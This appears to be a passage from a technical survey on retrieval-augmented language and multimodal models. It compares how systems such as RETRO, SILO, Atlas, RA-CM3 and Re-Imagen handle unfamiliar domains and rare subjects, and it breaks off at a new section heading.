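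Retrieving older documents can help a model predict articles about new events, because those articles also include older facts. In an article on the 2021 All-Ireland football final, retrieval helped RETRO predict the name of one of the teams, Tyrone. In another, on the Paralympics, it helped with the dates 25 August to 6 September 2020, when the Games were originally due to take place. But the sample was small, at 23 articles, and RETRO had already been trained on text in Wikipedia's style.

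The Pile, a collection of text from many sources, covers a wider range of domains. The table shows results, again in bits per byte, for half of the 16 parts on which Borgeaud and colleagues tested their largest model. The table also includes results for Jurassic-1, a parametric model with 178 billion parameters.

| Part of the Pile | Parametric model, 7 billion | RETRO, 7.5 billion | Jurassic-1 | Reduction in loss from parametric model to RETRO |
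|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code from GitHub | 0.420 | 0.199 | 0.358 | 53% |
| Out-of-copyright books | 0.803 | 0.400 | 0.890 | 50% |
| Biomedical articles | 0.588 | 0.419 | 0.579 | 29% |
| Court opinions | 0.576 | 0.499 | 0.514 | 13% |
| Patents | 0.603 | 0.583 | 0.537 | 3% |
| Research grant abstracts | 0.650 | 0.635 | 0.590 | 2% |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 1.200 | 1.178 | 0.857 | 2% |
| Mathematics problems | 1.177 | 1.164 | 1.037 | 1% |

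RETRO gained most on text that its datastore covered well. The datastore held about 375 billion tokens of code and 137 billion tokens of books, so both domains were familiar, and overlap between the datastore and the test text probably explains part of the gain.

Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the retrieved passages were unhelpful for the mathematics problems and the chat logs, either because the datastore had little relevant text or because the search failed to find it. Retrieval may also be unhelpful for mathematics because a retrieved problem can look almost the same as the test problem but contain different numbers, which makes its answer wrong for the test.

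Jurassic-1 beat RETRO on six of the 16 parts, the same six where retrieval helped RETRO least. This suggests that a much larger parametric model can be the better choice where the datastore is weak, although some of Jurassic-1's advantage may come from training on different text.

### Adding a datastore from the new domain

A developer who knows the new domain in advance can build a datastore for it. kNN-LM was an early test of this. In the experiment described earlier, giving a model trained on Wikipedia a datastore of books closed 63% of the perplexity gap between it and a model trained on books.

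Khandelwal and colleagues also gave the book-trained model a datastore of books. Its perplexity fell by only 8%, from 11.89 to 10.89, compared with 41% for the Wikipedia-trained model. Retrieval helped much more when the text was unfamiliar to the model. When the two sets of predictions were mixed, the best weight for the retrieved tokens was also higher, at 0.65 for the Wikipedia-trained model on books compared with 0.25 on familiar text.

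Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *SILO Language Models*. To avoid training on copyrighted or private text, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on public-domain text and openly licensed software. About 59% of the training data was code, 27% was legal text and only 0.2% was news. They then put text from each new domain in a datastore that the model could search at inference.

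The comparison model was Pythia, a parametric model of similar size trained on the much more varied Pile. Without a datastore, SILO matched Pythia fairly well on familiar text but fell behind elsewhere. The less a domain's wording overlapped with SILO's training text, the further SILO fell behind (correlation −0.72).

Min and colleagues tried retrieval in two ways, by putting a retrieved passage in the model's input and by using kNN-LM. The table gives perplexities for eight domains.

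| Test text | SILO alone | SILO with a passage in its input | SILO with kNN-LM | Pythia alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Research grant abstracts | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
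| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

With kNN-LM, SILO closed 91% of the average gap to Pythia. It overtook Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes, but closed only 28% of the gap on books and about half on Wikipedia and grant abstracts. Emails and clinical notes may contain a lot of repeated wording, which would make them easy to copy. Pythia had no datastore in this comparison. When Min and colleagues gave it one, it did better than SILO with retrieval, so training on varied text still had an advantage.

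The datastore has to be closely related to the test text to help much. Min and colleagues tested SILO on each of the seven Harry Potter novels, using datastores of about one billion tokens from other books. Average perplexity was 17.4 without retrieval and 16.5 when the datastore had no Harry Potter novels. It fell to 12.9 when the datastore included the other six. For example, in one passage about a mass breakout, from the sixth novel, the next word was "Azkaban", the wizards' prison. A general collection of fiction could not have supplied that name, but the retriever found it in a passage from the fourth novel about a character who had been sent to Azkaban without a trial.

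To find out why SILO still trailed Pythia in some domains, Min and colleagues replaced one part of the system at a time. Replacing SILO's language model with Pythia improved the results a lot, but replacing only the network that turned contexts into search vectors made little difference. SILO could therefore recognise similar contexts even in domains where it was poor at predicting the next word. This helps explain why kNN-LM did better than putting a passage in the input, which relied on SILO's language model, its weaker part, to interpret the passage.

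Retrieval improved classification accuracy as well as perplexity. On ten classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, kNN-LM raised SILO's average accuracy from 57.0% to 71.1%, just above Pythia's 70.8%. But on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 55.2%. Retrieval also made the system considerably slower.

### A small retrofitted model

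In *Retro-li*, Rashiti, Karunaratne and colleagues (2024) also tested new datastores, using a retrofitted model. They added RETRO's retrieval components to a GPT-2-based model, trained those components on Wikipedia text, and then switched to datastores from seven other domains without further training. The datastores were small, from 570,000 tokens for BBC news to 2.9 billion for a varied collection of web text.

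During training, they also added random noise to the vectors of the retrieved text so that the model would not rely too much on exact details. The table gives perplexities for a model that never used retrieval and for Retro-li with and without retrieved passages.

| Test text | No retrieval in training | Retro-li, no passages | Retro-li, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 130.3 | 129.2 | 127.7 |
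| Reuters news | 168.9 | 155.1 | 153.2 |
| US founding documents | 266.9 | 260.2 | 258.3 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 171.6 | 168.8 | 166.3 |
| Contracts | 330.0 | 318.4 | 314.3 |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 312.2 | 301.9 | 297.1 |
| SlimPajama (mixed web text) | 489.5 | 481.1 | 472.9 |

Retro-li had lower perplexity than the model without retrieval in every domain, but only by 2% to 9%, and all the perplexities were very high. Rashiti and colleagues attribute the improvement to retrieval itself. Their scores only partly support this, because in six of the seven domains at least half of the improvement remained when Retro-li had no passages. On Reuters news, 13.9 of the 15.8 points remained. Extra training alone doesn't explain this, because the model without retrieval had also continued training. Retro-li's additional 24 million parameters or the noise used in training may have helped.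 For models trained without noise, the passages accounted for more than half of the improvement in five of the seven domains.

A short round of fine-tuning worked much better than a new datastore. Rashiti and colleagues set aside 15% of the text from three of the domains and fine-tuned both models on it. For BBC news this was only 84,000 tokens, yet two passes cut the parametric model's perplexity from 143.0 to 57.8. Retro-li's perplexity started at 135.6 and never fell below 65.3. (The starting scores differ from the table's because this test counted different tokens.) The parametric model also reached slightly lower perplexities than Retro-li on Reuters news (29.6 against 31.9) and on CNN and Daily Mail news (26.4 against 27.9).

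Retrieval reduced the harm from training too long. After seven passes through the BBC text, the parametric model had overfitted, learning details of those articles that did not help with others. Its perplexity had risen to 134.3, while Retro-li's was 66.5. A developer could also avoid this problem by stopping training at the right time.

Training and retrieval can also be combined. In *Adaptation Approaches for Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Bhardwaj, Polovets and Sunkara (2022) adapted kNN-LM to seven domains. They trained small additional modules in the language model, added a datastore from the new domain and trained another module to adjust the scores of the retrieved tokens. On average, this improved perplexity by 17.1% over training alone and by 16% over a new datastore alone. The memories that Wei and colleagues trained in 2026 for biology, law and finance also adapt a finished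 model to a subject, but they use a network instead of a datastore.

### New kinds of question

MMLU tests Atlas on unfamiliar questions more than on unfamiliar text. Its 57 subjects range from abstract algebra to professional law, and Atlas searched a broad datastore of web pages and Wikipedia articles. Izacard and colleagues compared Atlas with closed-book T5 models of the same sizes after three kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives the accuracy of the largest models and the difference between Atlas and T5 at each size.

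| Fine-tuning | T5, 11 billion | Atlas, 11 billion | Gain, 770 million | Gain, 3 billion | Gain, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, separately for each subject | 36.1% | 43.4% | 9.8 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Five examples per subject, all subjects together | 43.5% | 56.4% | 15.6 | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| About 95,000 examples, including other exams | 54.0% | 65.8% | 13.9 | 9.5 | 11.8 |

Atlas scored 6.6 to 15.6 points higher than T5. Training on all the subjects together raised the largest Atlas model's score by 13 points and the largest T5 model's by 7, so Atlas seems to have learned more from examples in other subjects.

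The source of the retrieved passages also varied by subject. On average, about 15% came from Wikipedia and the rest from web pages, but the Wikipedia share was 73% for abstract algebra and 3% for questions about moral scenarios. One datastore with varied text can therefore serve many subjects without a developer choosing a collection for each.

We can't tell from these averages whether retrieval helped most in the subjects least familiar to T5. Retrieval also didn't make up for Atlas's smaller size and lower training compute. Chinchilla, a parametric model from 2022 with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.5% with five examples per subject in its prompt. Atlas scored 47.9% after fine-tuning on five examples per subject, even with a correction for its tendency to favour certain answer letters.

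Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, sorted questions by how familiar they were. They compared the test questions in Natural Questions with the questions used for fine-tuning and divided them into three groups:

- **Rephrased questions:** the training set has the same question in other words. "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics", for example, matches "who won the first Nobel Prize in physics".
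- **New combinations:** the training set contains all the parts of the question, but never together. It might ask when the next episode of one series comes out and who stars in another, while the test asks when the next episode of the other series comes out.
- **New entities:** the question names a person, place, work or other subject that no training question mentions.

Human annotators checked the groups. The table shows exact match in percent for two systems that retrieve passages and two closed-book models.

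| System | Passages | All questions | Rephrased | New combinations | New entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Yes | 53.1 | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| RAG | Yes | 44.5 | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| T5, 11 billion | No | 36.6 | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | No | 26.5 | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

Comparing RAG with BART is particularly useful because RAG uses BART as its language model. Retrieval made no real difference on rephrased questions, but it raised the score by 24.5 points on new combinations and by 34.3 on new entities. The overall gain of 18 points therefore came almost entirely from unfamiliar questions. The pattern was the same on TriviaQA, except that retrieval also helped somewhat with rephrased questions.

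Closed-book models often repeated answers from their fine-tuning data. When T5 answered questions about new combinations, 63.2% of its answers also occurred in the training data, compared with 53.3% for questions about new entities.

Unfamiliar names caused little trouble for systems that read passages. Liu and colleagues took 100 questions about new entities and replaced the name, both in the question and in the passages, with one from the training questions. Fusion-in-Decoder gave the same answer in 73 cases, and some of the 27 changed answers came from mistakes in the replacement. The model could apparently use the surrounding text to handle an unfamiliar name.

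New combinations were harder for the retrieval systems, partly because the retriever finds many passages about very common entities that are relevant but don't answer the question. Fusion-in-Decoder did worst on new combinations that named such entities, often countries. Asked how many farmers there are in the United States, it answered 2.2 million, which is the number of farms. The correct figure, 3.2 million, was in another passage from the same article.

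All these questions came from the same source as the training questions, and Wikipedia covered their subjects. An entity counted as new if it was missing from the fine-tuning questions, even if it had appeared in BART's or T5's pretraining data. The results are strong evidence that retrieval helps with new questions of the same kind as those in training, but they don't show how well it would work on, say, engineers' questions about a company's machines.

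### When the retriever fails

A relevant datastore helps only if the retriever can find the right passage. Liu and colleagues found that the top 20 passages from DPR, the retriever behind RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder, contained the answer for 89.5% of rephrased questions but only about 75% of questions with new combinations or new entities. Retrieving 100 passages raised these figures to 92% and about 83%. DPR was therefore less reliable on new questions. The part of Fusion-in-Decoder that reads the passages must also have had difficulty, because the model's scores fell by much more than DPR's drop of about 15 points.

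DPR is a dense retriever, which means it compares vectors. From training on questions and passages, it can learn that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, even though they share no words. But it can fail on distinctions that its training didn't cover. For example, it may give two drugs with similar names almost the same vector if both were rare in its training data.

Keyword search doesn't have this problem. BM25, the method that improved RETRO's perplexity in an experiment described earlier, gives each document the score

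score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

where the sum runs over the words t in the query. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, A is the average length, and k and b are constants. The weight of each word is

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents and n the number that contain the word. In a collection of one million clinical notes, a drug name that occurs in ten notes has a weight of 11.5, while "patient", if it occurs in half of them, has a weight of 0.7. These weights come from the new collection itself, so BM25 adjusts to a new domain without any training. Its weakness is that it finds nothing if the query and the document use different words.

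BEIR, a 2021 benchmark, made the difference widely known by testing retrievers on collections they had not trained on. Many dense retrievers did worse than BM25. Liu and colleagues cite it alongside their own results as evidence that dense retrievers generalise poorly. Developers have since trained dense retrievers on much more varied text, so the 2021 results may not apply to current ones. Min and colleagues still chose BM25 in 2023 for the version of SILO that put a passage in the model's input, because earlier work had found it better than dense retrievers for that purpose.

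How a retriever was trained to compare texts can affect results even on familiar material. Rashiti and colleagues trained early versions of Retro-li on Wikipedia text with two retrievers. One used ordinary BERT vectors, as RETRO does, and the other used SBERT, a version of BERT trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. With three passages per chunk, perplexity was 44.9 with BERT and 22.6 with SBERT, compared with 32.1 without retrieval. The model did worse with BERT retrieval than without retrieval in four of the five settings they tried, and worse with SBERT retrieval in two. The results varied a lot between training runs, and some runs got stuck, so the sizes of these differences are unreliable.

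Rashiti and colleagues also simulated an imprecise retrieval system by adding random noise to the retrieved text's vectors at test time. Even heavy noise raised perplexity by less than 1%. They took this as a sign that the model could run on faster but less accurate hardware. But the model seemed robust largely because the retrieved passages had helped so little to begin with, improving perplexity by only 1% to 2%. On BBC news, they had lowered perplexity by 1.4 points, and the strongest noise took away 0.6 of that.

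### Does pretraining with retrieval cause the robustness?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of pretraining with retrieval on results in unfamiliar domains. SILO and kNN-LM used retrieval only at inference, RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder added it in fine-tuning, and Retro-li was retrofitted with it after pretraining. Their results show that a model can benefit from retrieval in a new domain without having been pretrained with it. RETRO and Atlas were pretrained with retrieval, but Borgeaud and colleagues and Izacard and colleagues compared them with parametric models that had no retrieved documents during these tests.

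A comparison in the Atlas study comes closest to testing this. Izacard and colleagues pretrained four versions of the model, with the training text and the datastore each coming from either Wikipedia or the web. They then fine-tuned every version on question answering, fact-checking and dialogue, using a Wikipedia datastore. The table gives the average scores.

| Training text | Datastore in pretraining | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
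|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 42.4 | 50.6 |
| Web | Wikipedia | 41.2 | 50.4 |
| Web | Web | 41.1 | 49.4 |
| Wikipedia | Web | 39.8 | 46.9 |

The version of Atlas pretrained entirely on web text scored only 1.2 to 1.3 points below the version pretrained entirely on Wikipedia, even though it had to switch to a different datastore. In a separate comparison on the same tasks, a model without joint pretraining scored 30.0 with 64 examples and 34.9 with 1,024. Atlas therefore seems to have applied what it learned about using web passages to Wikipedia.

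Pretraining on Wikipedia text with a web datastore was the worst combination. Izacard and colleagues think the retrieved documents were less relevant, so the model learned less about using them. A developer who pretrains on specialised text may therefore need a matching datastore.

However, moving from the web to Wikipedia is a small change of domain, and all the versions were fine-tuned on examples of the tasks. A stronger test would compare two matched models, one pretrained with retrieval and one without, on, for example, clinical notes from a hospital that neither had seen. Both models would use the same retriever and the same datastore of clinical notes.

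## Do the benefits hold for models that handle images as well as text?

Retrieval helps models that handle images, especially with rare subjects, but there is less evidence than for text. In a matched comparison from 2022, a model pretrained with retrieved images and captions produced more realistic pictures and better captions than one pretrained without them. Replacing the image datastore can also change the style of a model's pictures without retraining the model. But the main studies did not test whether new images can correct an outdated fact. Retrieval also sometimes leads a model to copy irrelevant details or use a picture of the wrong person or place.

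### How a model searches images and text

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data. Its datastore can hold captioned photographs, illustrated articles and facts from tables. The model divides an image into small squares called patches and turns each one into a vector or a token. It can then process the image as a sequence, much as it processes text, and its attention can connect a word in a question with part of a picture.

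Many systems get their search vectors from CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so a system can use a written query to find a photograph, or a photograph to find an article.

Comparing images brings a new kind of error, because pictures of different people can look alike. Suppose someone submits a photograph of Andy Burnham outside 10 Downing Street and asks when this person became prime minister. The closest image in the datastore may show Keir Starmer in front of the same black door, and the article attached to it would be about the wrong man.

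### REVEAL: training the memory, retriever and generator together

*REVEAL* (Hu, Iscen and colleagues, 2022) extends REALM's approach, which trains the retriever through the model's predictions, to a datastore that mixes images and text. The datastore combines four sources: illustrated Wikipedia passages, captioned web images, questions and answers about pictures, and facts from Wikidata written out as text. One encoder processes all four, giving each entry a vector for search and a short sequence of vectors for the generator to read. This sequence takes up much less space than the full image and text.

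In pretraining, the model receives an image and the beginning of its caption, retrieves entries from the memory and predicts the remaining words:

loss = − log p(rest of caption | image, start of caption, retrieved entries)

REVEAL's generator processes all the retrieved entries together, as Atlas's does. The retriever's scores affect how much attention each entry receives, so training on the generator's predictions can also adjust those scores. Hu and colleagues call this attentive fusion. They first trained the retriever on likely matches to avoid the cold-start problem, which also arose in REALM. Joint training then gave better results than a fixed retriever based on ALIGN, Google's counterpart to CLIP.

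The REVEAL models have between 0.4 and 2.1 billion parameters. The largest scored 59.1% on OK-VQA, a test that requires outside knowledge to answer questions about pictures, and REVEAL also set new records in image captioning. The whole system works well, but these results don't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the earlier systems it beat also differed in design and training data.

### RA-CM3: a matched comparison

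RA-CM3 is a better test of what retrieval adds. Yasunaga, Aghajanyan and colleagues introduced it in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Modeling* (2022). It extends CM3, which predicts text and image tokens in a single sequence, so it can generate images from captions and captions from images.

Its retriever is CLIP with frozen weights. It encodes the caption and the image of each document separately and averages the two vectors. The retrieved documents m₁ to m_K go in front of the main document x, and the model minimises

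loss = − log p(x | m₁, …, m_K) − α log p(m₁, …, m_K)

The first term trains the model to predict the main document with the help of the retrieved ones. The second trains it to predict the retrieved documents. The model already has to process those tokens, so this adds training with little extra computation. A weight α of 0.1 worked best.

Yasunaga and colleagues trained RA-CM3, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, from scratch on 150 million captioned web images, which also served as its datastore. Each training document came with zero, one or two retrieved documents. Using more would have taken a lot of compute, because one image takes 1,024 tokens, 16 times the length of a RETRO chunk. To keep the model from finding the answer in the retrieved documents, the team searched with only the caption or only the image of the training document and skipped close matches.

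The comparison model was an ordinary CM3 with the same design, training data and training compute as RA-CM3. RA-CM3 retrieved only from its training data, so neither model had extra information. A third system returned the retrieved image or caption unchanged. The test images came from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes on which neither model had been fine-tuned.

| Task and measure | CM3 without retrieval | Retrieved item unchanged | RA-CM3 |
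|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from captions, FID (lower is better) | 29.5 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Captions for pictures, CIDEr (higher is better) | 71.9 | 84.1 | 89.1 |

FID measures how closely the overall statistics of a set of generated pictures match those of a set of real ones. CIDEr measures how many phrases a caption shares with human-written captions, giving more weight to distinctive phrases.

RA-CM3 clearly beat CM3, but returning a retrieved caption without generating anything was enough for 12.2 points of its 17.2-point lead, as the middle column shows. FID is even easier to improve by returning retrieved images, because real photographs look realistic whether or not they match the caption. RA-CM3 beat the retrieved items on both measures, so it did more than copy, but the size of its lead over CM3 is a poor measure of how well it combines retrieved material with what it learned in training.

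Yasunaga and colleagues also varied whether the model received relevant or random documents during training and testing. The table gives the resulting perplexities on MS-COCO.

| Documents in training | Documents in the test | Image perplexity | Text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 246 | 23 |
| Relevant | Random | 246 | 24 |
| Random | Relevant | 243 | 18 |
| Relevant | Relevant | 227 | 13 |

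Providing relevant documents just at test time gave half the full improvement for text, but only 3 of the 19 points for images. The model therefore had to learn how to use a retrieved picture. But the model in the third row could not have learned this in fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that the learning has to happen in pretraining.

The choice of documents mattered too. When the researchers simply took the closest matches, many were near-duplicates, and image perplexity was 244, almost as bad as with random documents. Skipping the near-duplicates lowered perplexity to 235. Randomly dropping a fifth of the words in the search query during training made the retrieved documents more varied and lowered it to 227.

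### MuRAG: much less practice with retrieved documents

*MuRAG* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google model with 527 million parameters, designed for answering questions. The model uses the same encoder to search its memory and read the results. One part of its pretraining loss trains the encoder to match each image or question with its own caption or passage, and the other trains the model to write the caption or answer. To save computation during pretraining, the model searches only a small memory made from the current batch of 4,096 examples.

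Chen and colleagues did not let MuRAG read retrieved text while it was captioning web images, because this memory also contained the captions it had to write. This task took up the first million of the 1.2 million pretraining steps and a third of the rest, so MuRAG read retrieved text in only about a ninth of its pretraining. It did, however, practise matching images with text throughout.

After fine-tuning, MuRAG scored 36.1 on WebQA, whose questions require finding one or two images or passages. The best earlier system scored 24.1, and MuRAG without its multimodal pretraining scored 23.5. Neither comparison isolates the effect of retrieval, since the pretraining also taught the model to connect pictures with words. When Chen and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand, MuRAG was right on 80% of the questions that relied on text but only 64% of those that relied on images. About half of its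 errors on the image questions were counting mistakes.

### Does the picture come from the retrieved example?

Rare subjects are a good test of retrieval because a model is less likely to have learned what they look like. Yasunaga and colleagues asked for pictures of a Ming Dynasty vase, the Oriental Pearl Tower and the Dragon and Tiger Pagodas. RA-CM3 reproduced their distinctive features, while CM3 and Stable Diffusion, another image generator without retrieval, had difficulty. Asked for a French flag on the moon, the models without retrieval drew an American one, probably because most pictures of a flag on the moon show that flag. However, each example is the best of 256 attempts as ranked by CLIP, and the researchers did not count how often the method succeeded.

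In a larger test, Chen, Hu and colleagues (*Re-Imagen*, 2022) fine-tuned Imagen, Google's image generator, with two retrieved images and captions per example. Human raters judged the resulting model's pictures of dog breeds, foods, landmarks, birds and cartoon characters, from common to rare. Re-Imagen's pictures were both faithful and realistic for 80% of prompts, at least 30% better than the best existing model. Most of the improvement was on rare subjects, which suggests that it came from the retrieved examples and not just the extra training.

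Imagen and Re-Imagen are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. At some of these steps, Re-Imagen estimates the noise ε twice, once with the retrieved images and once without, and combines the estimates:

ε̂ = ε(text) + w × [ε(text, retrieved images) − ε(text)]

The term in brackets is the change the retrieved images make to the estimate, and a weight w above 1 amplifies it. At other steps the model strengthens the effect of the text in the same way. Chen and colleagues alternate between the two because, without this, either the text or the retrieved images tended to dominate the picture.

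A model can benefit from retrieval on rare subjects without being pretrained with it. *ImageRAG* (2025) reports that three existing generators produced better pictures of rare concepts when given reference images, which were retrieved only at inference.

Changing the examples gives more direct evidence of what determines the output. Yasunaga and colleagues gave RA-CM3 a photograph of a person in a black jacket with part of the image missing. When they also gave it a picture of someone in a red jacket, the model filled in the jacket in red. They also showed the model two kinds of animal labelled only "animal X" and "animal Y", then asked it to label a new picture. The labels are meaningless outside the test, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining. With one example of each animal, RA-CM3 was right 78% of the time and CM3 53%, barely better than guessing. With eight of each,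 the scores were 90% and 56%. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the tests show that RA-CM3 can use a picture it is given but don't test whether its retriever would find the right one.

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without retrieving the right image. MuRAG correctly answered that the angel in a statue near Berlin's cathedral holds a dead boy, but it had retrieved the wrong photograph. The question offered only "dead" or "alive", so the model could have guessed, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it used clues in the text.

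Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, measured how often this happens on WebQA. They gave models either the correct images or random wrong ones and calculated

ratio = accuracy with wrong images / accuracy with correct images

A model that depends entirely on its images should have a ratio near zero. GPT-4o, which had no training on WebQA, had a ratio of 0.32. Two models fine-tuned on WebQA had ratios of 0.77 and 0.82, and the second answered 59.5% of questions correctly when given only wrong images. However, every answer in this test was yes or no, a colour, a shape or a number, so a fine-tuned model could often be right by learning which answers are common, without memorising anything about the subject. None of these models was pretrained with retrieval, and the test did not include RA-CM3,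 REVEAL or MuRAG.

### Changing the memory after training

Google Research's *Retrieval-augmented visual-language pre-training*, an introduction to REVEAL, cites models' outdated information about the American president as one reason for adding a memory. Hu and colleagues removed some of the memory's entries before fine-tuning. Restoring them afterwards raised accuracy by 6.7 points, so REVEAL could use entries that had been missing during fine-tuning. But this was an easier test than correcting outdated information because, as with "Lawrence" in REALM, the new entries filled a gap and did not replace a conflicting fact.

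Swapping the index after training has been tested in image generation. *Text-Guided Synthesis of Artistic Images with Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models* (2022) trained a generator that received the CLIP vectors of similar images from a database. When the database was then replaced with collections of art, the same model produced pictures in the new styles.

This changed the style of the pictures, but style has no single correct answer. Researchers could test facts by replacing photographs in the datastore of a tower before its renovation with ones taken afterwards, then asking the model to draw the tower. RA-CM3 would suit this test, but Yasunaga and colleagues did not change its datastore in their experiments.

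### New kinds of image

Re-Imagen's results show how much the choice of datastore can matter when the image domain changes. Chen and colleagues tested the model with a datastore from the same domain as the test and with one from outside it. The table gives FID, where lower is better.

| Test images | Imagen, no retrieval | Re-Imagen, outside datastore | Re-Imagen, matching datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
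| MS-COCO, everyday scenes | 7.27 | 6.88 | 5.25 |
| WikiImages, specific subjects | 6.44 | 5.80 | 5.88 |

On MS-COCO, the matching datastore improved results about five times as much as the outside one. The researchers attribute this to the model producing pictures closer in style to the test collection. On WikiImages, the outside datastore worked just as well, probably because it contained pictures of similar subjects. A model can therefore get a better FID in a new domain by matching the look of the pictures, without learning more about what they show.

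According to *DP-RDM* (2024), earlier work adapted an image generator to a new domain without fine-tuning by changing the retrieval dataset. RA-CM3's test on MS-COCO also involved a new collection, but RA-CM3 and CM3 had both learned from a very broad range of web images. Yasunaga and colleagues did not compare how much retrieval helps with familiar kinds of picture, such as holiday photographs, and with unfamiliar ones, such as medical scans.

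### Copying the wrong parts of a picture

Retrieval can make an image generator copy irrelevant details from the retrieved images or leave out objects named in the prompt. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *AR-RAG* that when ImageRAG retrieved an apple on a tree for a prompt about an apple, the new picture included the branches. For a prompt about a green cup and a yellow bowl, it copied the pattern from a green Starbucks cup. For a prompt about a white dog and a blue potted plant, it produced only the dog. Retrieved images rarely contain both objects in an unusual pair, and the model can follow the composition of those images instead of the prompt.

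Qi and colleagues could not get the original RA-CM3, so they applied its method to Janus-Pro, a pretrained image generator, by fine-tuning it on 50,000 captioned images, each paired with one retrieved image. They compared this model with their own method, FAiD, which retrieves patches instead of whole images. As FAiD generates each patch, it looks for stored patches with similar surroundings and blends them in according to how well they fit.

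| Measure | Janus-Pro | With RA-CM3's method | With FAiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, following short prompts | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| GenEval, counting only | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| GenEval, position only | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| DPG-Bench, following detailed prompts | 77.3 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| FID (lower is better) | 14.3 | 12.4 | 6.7 |

With RA-CM3's method, the pictures looked more like real ones but followed the prompts less well. FID can improve when an image generator copies the look of a photograph, much as perplexity can improve when a language model copies text. The original RA-CM3 may not have this weakness, because it learned to use retrieved documents from the start of training and could receive two of them with their captions. FAiD's advantage is also uncertain. Qi and colleagues did not report results for Janus-Pro fine-tuned on the same images without retrieval, and a training-free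 version of patch retrieval raised the GenEval score by only 0.01.

The quality of the retrieved pictures also matters. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-Image received the same prompt with different reference images. When the images were blurry, the model filled in missing details from its parametric knowledge, sometimes wrongly. A picture of only the front of a car could lead to an incomplete car, and unrelated figures or text could end up in the result. Conflicting pictures could confuse the model.

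### Finding the right subject, not a lookalike

The mistake of retrieving Starmer for a photograph of Burnham is hard to fix with better image matching alone, because the two pictures are similar. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026) describes a retriever, KBMR, trained to match the subject of an image instead of its appearance. KBMR's first result was correct more often than the best CLIP-type retriever's, by 11.4 points on E-VQA and 14.7 points on InfoSeek, two sets of image questions based on Wikipedia. Using KBMR in existing question-answering systems raised their accuracy on E-VQA by up to 9.2 points.

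Standard tests may also make retrieval look better than it is. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, point out that the picture in a typical question shows the main subject of the article that has the answer, so a retriever can find the article by matching the picture and ignoring the question's text. The leading retrievers did about as well with the picture alone as with both picture and text.

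Lee and colleagues therefore built RETINA, a test in which the picture shows something related to the article's subject. For example, a question might show the Eiffel Tower and ask where the engineer it is named after was born. The answer is in the article on Gustave Eiffel. Existing retrievers did much worse on RETINA, so high scores on the older tests overstate how well these retrievers combine a picture with a question.

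### Training since 2025

Recent work has mostly trained multimodal models to use retrieval after pretraining, often one component at a time. The retriever in *mKG-RAG* (2025) learns from questions paired with the correct evidence, not from the generator's predictions. *BERAG* (2026) trains the answer generator to weight the retrieved documents, with a training signal at every token of the answer. The paper contrasts this with earlier methods that trained the retriever and generator jointly. *Wiki-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve reasoning over retrieved Wikipedia documents and adjusts the search results by rule during training.

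Two other systems change the form of the retrieved material. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Continuous Memory for Vision-Language Models*, compress images and text into eight vectors. This resembles REVEAL's compressed memory, but their model stays frozen when it uses the vectors, so a developer can add the memory to a finished model. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) describes a captioning model that trains without images. It learns to write a caption using similar captions from a store of about 16 million, and at test time an image replaces the text query.

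The most recent of these studies, *Read Before You Use* (2026), also tests whether such training carries over to a different retrieval system. The researchers trained models with four and eight billion parameters to use retrieved visual memories, then connected them to three memory systems not used in training. The larger model answered 60.5% of questions correctly on average, beating Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a model four times its size, and coming within 1.9 points of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. This is good evidence that training after pretraining can teach a skill that works with more than one memory system. However, none of these studies repeats REVEAL's joint pretraining or compares it with training after pretraining.

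## Is it better to add retrieval during pretraining or afterwards?

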